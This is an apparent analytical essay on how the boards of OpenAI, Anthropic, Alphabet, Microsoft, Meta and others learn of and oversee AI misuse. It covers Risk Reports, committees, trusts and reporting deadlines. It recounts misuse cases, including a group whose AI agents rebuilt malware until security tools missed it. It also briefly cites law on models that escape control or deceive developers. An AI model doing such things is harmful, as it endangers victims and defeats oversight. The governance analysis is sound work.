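Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation may not be supervising the PBC as closely as the agreements intended. It cites the Hugging Face intrusion, the aging Preparedness Framework and the committee's lack of publicly known staff. It also objects to Taylor's testimony that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, so he may not have meant to deny its oversight role. But he chairs both boards, and his answer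 is consistent with the critics' concern.

Their most concrete complaint is that the two boards have almost the same members. In September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. By the campaign's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of the six, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

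D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on the PBC's board, so they learn whatever it is told. But nearly everyone who could overrule that board for the Foundation is also a member of it. If those directors have accepted management's account of a misuse problem at one meeting, they are unlikely to challenge it at the next.

The agreements required OpenAI to appoint, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. The critics complained in September that OpenAI had not yet named one. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who also joins the committee and will be a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. His appointment answers that complaint but leaves most of the overlap in place. The Foundation said in its announcement that its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing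 assumptions".

The critics openly oppose the restructuring, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal. In 2026 they rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, because of Kolter's testimony. They rated it "potentially noncompliant" on the rule that directors consider only the mission, but they inferred this largely from the year's incidents. The safeguard failures behind an intrusion don't show that a director put profit first.

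OpenAI could settle some of this in the annual public report on its mission that the agreements require from the PBC. The critics have asked the company to use the report to explain how the committee learned of safety and security incidents, what it did about them, and when it delayed a release. The first report was due about a year after the restructuring closed in late October 2025. OpenAI had not published one when the critics wrote in September 2026. Its safety news page shows none between October 7 and November 9, although the company might have posted it elsewhere. The closest item on that page, judging by its title, is a community safety report of October 30, which came with new protections for teenagers.

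## Anthropic: the board, its safety and risk committee and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has promised in writing to send its directors a specific safety document, the Risk Report, along with staff criticisms of the draft. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees elect most of the directors, gets the same material. A director who read all of it would know a good deal about catastrophic risk but might still know little about fraud and hacking, which make up much of the misuse Anthropic has described in public.

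### Who elects the directors

In early October 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats, one of them empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and it also had the right to fill the empty seat.

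The trust therefore controlled four of the seven seats but had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the trust's three directors had wanted stricter identity checks after a bad misuse finding and the other three had not, he would have made the decision.

Anthropic added new classes of shares when it went public in November. According to Anthropic's S-1 filing, the trust generally elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the authorized seats. A company whose members are the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders can use that share to block any candidate outside investors support for the remaining seats, but not to vote out the trust's directors.

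Daniela Amodei also chairs the board. The chair and the chief executive usually set a board's agenda, so two executives probably decide how much time Anthropic's directors spend on misuse.

The board's safety and risk committee would be the natural place to discuss misuse findings at length, but the company's safety framework does not mention it. Any document or vote the framework gives directors goes to the whole board, so it entitles committee members to nothing extra. It also does not give the committee the power to stop a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has. Members may see more under the committee's own rules or by asking.

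The trustees are further from the company's daily work. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They have a right to advance notice of certain board actions that may materially affect the business or its organization, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. That right might cover a merger, but it would not cover the discovery of a fraud ring, because that is not a board action.

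### From draft to boardroom

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the rules for Risk Reports. It took effect in July and was still the newest version when Anthropic (2026) updated its list of versions on December 2.

Company specialists assess the risks and write a draft. They then ask colleagues to criticize it, especially for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually consult trusted outsiders. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models. Once they approve the report, they must promptly share it with the board and the trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback.

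Suppose a draft called account bans an effective safeguard. An investigator who had watched the operator of the chikungunya platform return within days could object. Whether or not the drafters corrected the sentence, the objection would go with the report to the chief executive, and then to the directors and trustees. This is a sensible remedy for editing that keeps a fact but removes the doubts about it.

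The remedy depends on how much of the feedback reaches the directors. The policy does not specify whether they get it in full, so they could receive only a short summary of lengthy objections. The outsiders' comments may not reach them at all, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must pass on the internal feedback but are not required to pass on the comments they receive from outsiders.

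Directors also hear about the decision after management has made it. A board can overrule its chief executive, but the model may already be on sale by then, and withdrawing a product that customers depend on is much harder than delaying its release. The policy requires directors to approve a Risk Report in only one situation, which concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk.

Suppose ten groups could use Claude to develop a weapon, and nine of them would switch to a rival's model if Claude refused. The absolute risk from Claude includes all ten groups, while the marginal risk includes only the one with no alternative. A company could use this reasoning to justify releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic therefore requires both the board and the trust to approve a Risk Report if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. The report must then compare Anthropic's capabilities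 and safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Misuse findings would be important evidence in such a case. The chikungunya platform sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse, which suggests that at least some users can turn to another model. Directors would need to know how common this is before they accepted the argument, and Anthropic's threat intelligence team is better placed to tell them than anyone who only runs tests.

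The policy does not specify who decides whether the role is major. The RSO's listed duties include judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy, so the RSO probably decides. If so, one of the two people who can normally approve a report alone would also judge whether their approval is enough.

### Where fraud and hacking fall

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy sets out four kinds of AI capability that call for stronger protection. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one concerns AI that automates research. None concerns hacking, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought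 the company has to deal with them in practice.

Two cases from Anthropic's September misuse report show how much this leaves out. In the first, a group that the company linked to Russian espionage used AI agents to monitor whether security products had detected its malware. If the products had, the agents rebuilt the malware until they no longer detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

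The second case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to leak it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. They also used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A director might reasonably ask how long it took to notice the stolen key.

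Neither case had to appear in a Risk Report. The policy lists threat intelligence among the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons, as a way to find out whether users can get around the safeguards. If the ShinyHunters affiliates had discovered a trick that also worked on the biology filters, it would belong in the report's discussion of how well those filters work, but the thefts themselves would not. For less than catastrophic harms, the policy refers readers to the company's Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to its research on the effects of AI on society.

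The trust's briefings have similar limits. Anthropic promises to brief the trustees regularly on matters related to the Risk Reports, including model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. A briefing on safeguards would almost certainly cover some misuse, but Anthropic could keep its promise without ever telling the trustees about the Russian group.

Directors might also learn of such cases from a few other documents. The board and the trust receive the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for the company's safeguards rather than reporting findings. The board also gets updates on staff reports that Anthropic may have broken the policy, but a customer's crime is not a breach by Anthropic. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the trust, so the trustees presumably examine the company's claims about its effect on the world. The report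 is organized around five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and strengthening democracy, but none is specifically about stopping misuse.

Securities law may give directors a stronger reason to ask about misuse that could hurt the business, because they can be personally liable for material misstatements in the documents a company uses to sell shares. But very few cases of misuse would be large enough to be material for a company of Anthropic's size. The fake dating apps, for example, probably made no visible difference to its revenue.

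Management may well tell the directors about such cases, but the policy does not require it. A rule would matter most for the cases Anthropic does not publish.

### What the August report did with evidence of misuse

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering the period up to July 15. The report's most revealing evidence about misuse comes from contractors rather than customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes what happened.

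AI companies pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's platforms for this work. A setting meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have caught. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but often not well enough to keep out even an unsophisticated attacker.

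After finding the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model read everything the contractors had written and flag possible help with biological weapons. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming. They found nothing clearly malicious, although a handful of conversations could have served good or bad purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the danger to the public.

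That conclusion is probably right, partly because most of the conversations were short. But the search was weakest at detecting malicious people working for Anthropic's vendors, which is where it mattered most. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that a malicious person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer. Their requests would look much like everyone else's, since red-teamers are paid to ask for dangerous things. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that the model flagged, and one of the 378 came from a malicious person, there was a 92% chance (348/378) that the staff didn't read it.

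This is still more useful to a director than most of what Anthropic publishes about misuse. Unlike the September misuse report, it includes how many exchanges the company searched, how many it flagged and how many a person read, so a reader can judge how hard Anthropic looked.

The same report describes a second failure. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outsider that a few contractors had obtained an access key through a flaw and were using models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's strongest models. The contractors had access for several weeks, and for about two of them the model had no blocking filters for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

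Anthropic also corrected its first Risk Report. In February it had rated the risk from its models "very low" without considering the contractors' platforms, and it now thinks the rating should have been "low". Management did not know about the gap, so even a candid briefing in February would have misled the board. Anthropic admitted that there may be similar problems it has not yet found.

Mowshowitz thought better of Anthropic after reading the August report because the company disclosed alarming facts it could have kept to itself, though his view depended on it not having left out the worst. The report is good evidence that embarrassing facts sometimes get past management. Directors were due to receive a fuller version, so the public one also sets a minimum for what they knew. It is not public whether directors heard about the missing filters in April, when Anthropic fixed the problem,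 or only with the finished report.

### Checks on what management leaves out

Three groups besides the directors can notice when a Risk Report leaves something out. The first is employees. Anthropic must give the final, unredacted report to at least 200 of them, and a minimally redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. A misuse investigator who knew of a serious case could see that it was missing. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the unredacted report. Anthropic narrowed the group because some information is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows. That is reasonable, but the policy does not require the 200 to include anyone who investigates misuse.

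Outside reviewers can also read the report with few or no redactions and publish their opinion of its reasoning. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. Version 3.2, which took effect on April 29 (Anthropic, 2026), gave the trust the power to approve reviewers and to demand a review of all or part of a report. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have about 30 days to comment, so directors may well have discussed it before they learn what the reviewers think.

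The evaluation group METR had already reviewed the February report's section on automated research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) drew on five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review. Outside review can evidently make a difference, but METR was not examining the section on biological weapons and had no particular reason to ask whether a filter was running on the contractors' platforms.

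An external review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version omits important information. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), summarizing a Financial Times story, reported on November 19 that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. If that part is the research threshold, the next heavily redacted Risk Report will need an outside reviewer whether or not the trust asks for one.

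Anthropic also hires a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer would notice if the chief executive had failed to send a report to the board, but does not judge the substance, so a report that omitted the year's most important misuse case would pass.

For the August report, Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) places this review in the chapter on misaligned AI, so it did not check the misuse evidence. According to The Next Web, Claude called the chapter largely faithful but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also revealed that senior people had disagreed about raising the risk rating. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them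 fair. A similar review of the threat intelligence team's case files would cost little and could show directors which cases the drafters had left out. The drawback is that Claude would be assessing how much harm people had done with it.

### Whether the trust can be overruled

The trustees' access to information is worth more if they can act on what they learn, and critics have doubted for years that they can. An older critique, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, under conditions that Anthropic had not published. It also argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

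In October 2026, loops looked for the override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and did not find it. Stockholders could convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one, but only with the trust's consent. From this, loops inferred that any way to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust's agreement, which was not public at the time.

After reading the S-1 later that month, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The original worry was that investors would push the trust aside to protect their money. The founders include the chief executive and the president, whom the trust's directors are supposed to supervise. If the trustees replaced two directors for accepting management's assurances about misuse too easily, management could try to rally the staff against the trustees. OpenAI's employees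 sided with their chief executive against the board in November 2023, so the need for employees' support may not protect the trust much when the founders are popular.

Still, calling the trust "powerless" now seems too strong. In 2023 it could elect one of five directors, and it now has the right to elect a majority. The founders' 50.1% does not count in those elections. The trust can also refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, which gives it a veto in perhaps the most dangerous situation the policy covers. To override the trust, the founders would have to campaign openly against their own trustees, which would be embarrassing, so they would presumably not attempt it over a minor dispute.

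Some of these powers are less secure than the right to elect directors. The briefings, the external reviews and the veto exist only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can change after consulting the trust, even if the trust disagrees. Directors who removed these rights against the trust's wishes would risk being replaced, because the trust elects most of the board, but replacing them would be a drastic response to losing a briefing.

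The trustees' more immediate problem with misuse is that they may not know when to act. They can remove a director who ignored a serious fraud problem, but the policy gives them no clear right to hear about the fraud or see the case files. An outside review would help at least with the biology evidence, and the trustees can order one without anyone's permission. The Next Web and Mowshowitz both noted that the trustees had not asked for a review of the August report. The trustees had held that power for less than four months, and they may have been satisfied with a report with so many admissions. Mowshowitz thought they should ask for a review next time.

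## Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX: AI misuse within a large company's board agenda

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, also build advanced AI, but their directors oversee other large businesses too, such as search engines, cloud computing, social networks, warehouses or rockets. The directors have to divide their attention between those businesses and any findings of AI misuse, and it may not be obvious which committee should hear such findings.

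### Which committee would hear about it

Google's parent company, Alphabet, set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 to oversee its main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. A large fraud that relied on Gemini, Google's AI model, could fit any of those four categories. The charter on Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* page does not mention AI, but Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) says the committee helps oversee risks related to AI "as needed".

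The committee can call any employee to a meeting, investigate with full access to the company's records, and hire outside experts. Managers responsible for risk and compliance may contact it personally at any time, but they don't have to. The committee receives management's reports "as necessary or appropriate", so someone first has to decide that a misuse finding is worth reporting.

That person might also be unsure where to send it. The full board oversees cybersecurity itself, and the committee's charter excludes risks that the board or another committee oversees directly. If investigators caught a criminal group using Gemini to write malware, a manager could treat this as a cybersecurity matter for the full board or as a legal and reputational one for the committee. By "cybersecurity", Alphabet probably means the security of its own systems, but the published documents leave this unclear.

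Investors also complained that Alphabet removed civil and human rights from its committees' charters in the October reorganization. These had been a formal part of the audit committee's job since 2020, so a case of a government using Gemini to track dissidents would fairly clearly have gone to that committee. The board replied that it oversees human rights risks from AI as a whole, and that broad categories keep its committees "nimble and flexible".

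The same investors held up Microsoft as a company that had assigned AI oversight to a committee. By 2024 its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversaw responsible AI. Meta reorganized its committees in 2025 and now has one for audit and privacy and another for risk and strategy, according to Meta (2026). The audit and privacy committee oversees accounting, privacy, and "product and regulatory compliance", according to Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee of the Board of Directors* (2025). Chatbot misuse could come under product compliance, or the risk and strategy committee could take it up.

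### Where the safety frameworks stop

The companies' safety frameworks mostly send risk assessments to executives. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, internal councils approved the company's response when a model neared a dangerous level of capability. One was Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Alphabet's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, co-chairs that council and also oversees the company's work on responsible AI, legal matters, risk and compliance. He is therefore well placed to tell directors what the council has learned, or to decide not to.

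Under Microsoft's framework of the same month, assessments went to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates. The framework was also subject to the company's ordinary internal audit and board oversight, a looser connection than a duty to send directors a report. Amazon relied on its senior leadership team, and Meta on "senior-level decision-makers". xAI, the developer of Grok, planned in August 2025 to designate "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks.

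| Company | Board committee closest to AI misuse | Recipient in the safety framework | Date of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Risk and Compliance Committee | Internal councils, including the Trust & Compliance Council | Committee: October 2025; framework: February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Executive officers or their delegates | Committee: 2024; framework: February 2025 |
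| Meta | Audit & Privacy Committee, possibly Risk & Strategy Committee | "Senior-level decision-makers" | Committee: June 2025; framework: February 2025 |
| Amazon | Not confirmed | Senior leadership team | Framework: February 2025 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Not confirmed | "Risk owners" | Framework: August 2025 |

Amazon and SpaceX may well have assigned the subject to a committee too. Companies also revise their frameworks often, so newer versions could name other recipients. Even if a framework names only executives as recipients, they can still brief directors under the company's general rules on risk. But those rules leave more to management's judgment than Anthropic's compulsory Risk Reports do.

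### Thirty meetings a year

The three members of Alphabet's risk committee, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, also make up its audit committee. In 2025 the audit committee met 13 times. The risk committee met once because it was only founded in October, but its charter requires at least four meetings a year. Washington also chairs the compensation committee, which met five times, and the full board met eight times. If the risk committee meets four times a year and the others meet as often as they did in 2025, she will have about 30 meetings a year at Alphabet. Her main job is at Salesforce, where she is president, chief operating officer and chief financial officer.

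The agenda is long as well. Alphabet's board listed nine areas of risk that AI may affect, including privacy, competition, online child welfare and the company's reputation. It did not name fraud, hacking or weapons. If the risk committee met four times a year for three hours each time and divided its time equally among those nine areas and misuse, misuse would get 72 minutes a year across Gemini, YouTube and Google Cloud. That estimate is generous, since the committee also has to deal with risks unrelated to AI.

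Directors have legal obligations on some of the subjects that compete with AI misuse for their time, whereas a case of misuse, such as a fraud ring using a chatbot for a month, rarely involves a court deadline. Meta's audit and privacy committee oversees a privacy program that the company adopted to comply with an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, so directors can't postpone that work for lack of time. Alphabet agreed to create its risk committee in 2025 to settle a stockholder lawsuit over its antitrust problems, so the committee presumably gives competition law high priority.

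A company's size also makes each case look smaller. Meta's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $56.31 billion, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy Filing summary*. If scammers used Meta's AI to steal $5 million, the amount stolen would equal about 0.01% of that revenue. Managers who rank risks by their financial effect on the company would not report such a case to directors, even though the victims would have lost just as much if a small startup had made the model.

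### What founder control changes

Directors who learn of a serious problem need some way to make management fix it. Their strongest threat is to replace the chief executive, but a founder with most of the votes can make that threat ineffective.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes in April 2026, because one class of its stock carries ten votes per share. Their combined 52.7% is enough to elect every director or remove any of them without giving a reason. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, holds less than 1% of the votes. Outside directors could hold back a Gemini release over his objections as long as the founders didn't side with him. Founder control could even help them, since two people already on the board could settle the matter quickly.

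Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chief executive and chair, and he controls a majority of the votes. Elon Musk has a similar position at SpaceX. Each man can replace the directors who are supposed to supervise him, so they can't realistically dismiss him. They can still ask for misuse findings, argue with him and resign in public, which would embarrass him. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling stockholder, so their directors have more of a board's usual power over the chief executive.

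In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive withholds information for fear that the board will overrule him. Zuckerberg runs little risk of that because he controls Meta, so he has less to lose by telling his directors everything. Founder control might therefore leave them better informed than directors of a company without a controlling founder, but less able to act on what they know. Whether this happens at Meta is not public.

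### What stockholders asked for

Shareholders who think directors pay too little attention to AI can put a proposal on the company's ballot. These proposals are usually only requests, but the board has to explain why it opposes them, and that explanation may be the clearest public account of who oversees what.

The most relevant proposal went to Alphabet's stockholders in June 2026. A Canadian church pension plan and other investors asked the board to add AI to the audit committee's charter, especially AI risks to the human rights of users and others. The committee would have reviewed how Alphabet carries out its AI policies and discussed significant matters with the full board. The board answered that all the directors already discuss AI regularly, that its committees cover the related risks, and that its members have enough technical expertise without "prescriptive mandates".

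The proposal got 3.73% of the vote. The founders can defeat any proposal, but this one would have failed without their votes. If they voted against it and everyone else voted, it won only about 8% of the votes they don't hold (3.73/47.3). A proposal at the same meeting to give every share one vote won 31.10% overall, which by the same calculation is about 66% of the votes the founders don't hold. Alphabet's outside stockholders are evidently willing to vote against the board's position, but few did so over a committee charter. Some may have agreed with the board that AI is too important to leave to three directors.

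Two other AI proposals at the same meeting won somewhat more support. One was for an outside assessment of how to reduce false information from Google's AI, and it received 9.26% of the vote. The board opposed it, citing the company's policies and technical safeguards and more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which staff tried to make its AI misbehave. Stockholders can't learn from those exercises how often people outside the company used Gemini to deceive someone, or whether the directors know.

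The other proposal, from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked for a report on how Alphabet oversees the data it uses for AI. It got 12.21% of the vote. A proposal on the same subject got 13.36% at Microsoft in December 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Unlike Microsoft, Alphabet has founders who hold a majority of the votes. The 12.21% corresponds to about 26% of the votes they don't hold, so the proposal was probably about twice as popular with ordinary investors at Alphabet as at Microsoft.

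Proposals about political bias in AI have received much less support. At Microsoft in 2025, a request for a report on censorship in generative AI got 0.69% of the vote. At Alphabet, a request for a report on how the company oversees religious and political bias in its AI got 0.46%, according to PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI*. All 13 shareholder proposals at Alphabet's 2025 meeting failed, according to TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-elect Entire Board*.

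The National Legal and Policy Center's data proposal was on the ballot at Meta's May 2026 shareholder meeting. Boardroom Alpha, which summarizes company filings, reports that the board called further reporting duplicative and pointed to existing risk reviews and the audit and privacy committee. Another proposal asked Meta to study whether it could tie executives' pay to improvements in child safety. Proxy Impact (2026) argued for it partly by citing press reports that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual roleplay with minors. Quartr describes support for the shareholder proposals at the meeting as low.

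Stockholders may soon lose this way of getting answers, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has proposed rescinding the federal rule on shareholder proposals, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*. Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, reported that Microsoft has agreed to preserve these rights through 2027 whatever the SEC does. If other companies don't do the same, their boards will have less reason to put in writing how they oversee AI. In its reply to the pension plan, for example, Alphabet said that its risk committee covers AI "as needed".

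### The case for relying on established committees

Large companies have had decades to work out how bad news reaches directors. Alphabet's internal audit team reports significant issues to the audit committee, and the company does a company-wide risk assessment every year. Employees can complain anonymously to the audit committee, but only about accounting and auditing. The independent directors meet without management at every regular board meeting, and the chair is not an executive, whereas Anthropic's president chairs its board. A newer developer would have to build much of this while releasing a model every few weeks.

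A broad committee can also examine schemes that use several of a company's products. A fraudster might write messages with Gemini, send them through Gmail, advertise on YouTube and host a fake bank on Google Cloud. A committee that oversaw only AI models would see just the use of Gemini and might consider it minor. Alphabet's risk committee could ask about all four. It could also compare Gemini's record on banned users who return with that of Gmail, which has dealt with the problem for much longer.

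But these advantages depend on someone recognizing the problem and passing it on. Auditors are good at checking whether staff followed a procedure, but they are less likely to notice a customer who has found a harmful use that no procedure covers.

*Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), which Investor Advocates for Social Justice wrote to win votes against Microsoft, states that the company's first review failed to identify the Israeli military's misuse of its technology. A second review, which followed press reports, found that the military had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. The investors also say employees had been raising such risks since 2024.

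This case mainly involved cloud storage, where a provider may see much less of a customer's activity than an AI developer sees in a chat. But Microsoft had the committees, auditors and lawyers that newer developers lack, and by this account it still learned of the misuse from journalists. It is not public whether any director had heard the employees' warnings before then. In June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on its work with national security agencies, according to *Microsoft verschärft Menschenrechtskontrollen nach Militär-Skandal* (2026).

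The investors want Microsoft to publish a report on how well its checks detect customers, such as militaries, who misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. They hold more than $300 million in Microsoft stock, up from $80 million the year before. Stockholders are due to vote on the proposal on December 8, 2026. A similar proposal got 26.34% of the vote in 2025, roughly seven times the support for Alphabet's charter change.

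## How often directors hear, and what triggers an urgent report

Directors who are entitled to a misuse finding may still receive it too late to act on it. Companies report to directors on a fixed schedule, before releasing a model, or in response to an event, and each type of report misses a different kind of misuse.

### What each route misses

Directors who rely on scheduled reports will often learn of an attack that lasts a few weeks after it has ended. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks. If a board meets every 13 weeks, the chance that a meeting falls during an attack of that length is about 23% (3/13), and the company might not have noticed the attack by then. The delay hardly affects efforts to stop the attack, since directors aren't responsible for shutting down stolen keys. Anthropic contained the contractors' unauthorized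 use of Mythos Preview within 90 minutes, and waiting for the board would have slowed it down. The delay does more damage if directors meanwhile make a decision that the finding would have changed.

Reports before a release focus on the new model, so they can overlook misuse of older ones, such as the bird flu researcher's work with two of Anthropic's weakest models. An unreleased model also has few users who could have misused it, so the review has to rely mostly on tests.

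For an urgent report, a company needs an escalation trigger, a written condition that obliges staff to inform a higher body before its next scheduled report. A trigger suits a single dramatic case but can miss harm that builds up slowly. If staff must alert the board to any fraud above $1 million, a thousand frauds of $5,000 each will not trigger an alert, though the victims lose $5 million in total. Staff also have to recognize that what they have found is serious. The OpenAI staff who saw no need to stop the evaluation behind the Hugging Face intrusion were unlikely to alert a director urgently.

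### A delay of up to seven months

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Since July 2026, each report has had a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication, and the report only has to be complete up to that date. Anthropic introduced the date so that staff could write a thorough report without having to add recent changes at short notice.

The August 2026 Risk Report came out on August 14 and covered the period up to July 15. If investigators had found a serious biology case on July 16, the report could have left it out. The next report isn't due until mid-February 2027, so about seven months could pass before a Risk Report had to take the case into account. If Anthropic published again after three months, the delay would be about four months. The first two reports came out in February and August, about six months apart, which is roughly the longest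 interval the company allows itself.

Seven months is the longest delay the schedule permits, and the actual delay may be shorter. A Risk Report may include newer information, though Anthropic doesn't promise that the newer information will be complete. Directors may also get the report before the public does, and management can tell them about a case without waiting for the report.

The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days of the ban, much faster than this reporting schedule. Anthropic had finished its initial investigation by July 8, a week before the coverage date, so the August report could take the case into account about three months after the first blocked request in May. If Anthropic had first discovered the platform on July 16, the wait could have lasted until February. An operator who needed a week to recover from each ban could have returned about 30 times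 by then.

Directors need to know the pattern of those returns before they make decisions that depend on it, but they don't need to hear about each one. Five versions of Anthropic's safety framework took effect within 134 days in 2026, so a finding delayed by 213 days could reach the board too late for five revisions that need its approval.

### Anthropic's urgent reports

Anthropic has an escalation trigger for its board, but it concerns the company's own conduct. Staff can report, anonymously if they like, that Anthropic may have broken its safety framework. If the company determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, it must "promptly notify the Board", though the framework doesn't define "promptly". The board also gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those the company did not substantiate, so directors can question a dismissal they find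 odd. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director.

The trigger might have applied to the filters missing from the contractors' platforms, if an employee had noticed the gap and reported it as a breach. It would not have applied to the chikungunya platform, because the customer, not Anthropic, broke the rules. Anthropic may also take time to disclose a failing safeguard. It promises to track noteworthy departures from the practices described in a Risk Report and disclose them, generally in a later Risk Report.

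Anthropic also publishes some risk analyses outside the normal schedule. It does so when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A wave of abuse involving an old model would not trigger one of these updates.

In April 2026 Anthropic added a requirement to brief the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust "regularly", but it did not specify an interval, so monthly and annual briefings could both arguably satisfy it. OpenAI has likewise promised its Safety and Security Committee regular reports without specifying how often. The committee also gets briefings before major releases, so it may be briefed most often when OpenAI is launching models quickly.

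### Legal deadlines

The law sets firmer deadlines, but mainly for reporting to governments. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used in training, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

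Very little misuse counts as a critical safety incident. One kind of incident is injury or death after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Two others involve a model that escapes control or deceives its developer. The kind most relevant to misuse is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done something specific, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The harm from the fake dating apps would be far too small to qualify, and the ShinyHunters attack would not meet the oversight condition because the group's affiliates directed it.

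The 24-hour rule is also narrow, because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. It would not have required OpenAI to call the police when the company banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, even if SB 53 had been in force and OpenAI had considered the danger imminent. Nobody had been hurt yet, and what Van Rootselaar described to ChatGPT was not one of the catastrophic risks in the law.

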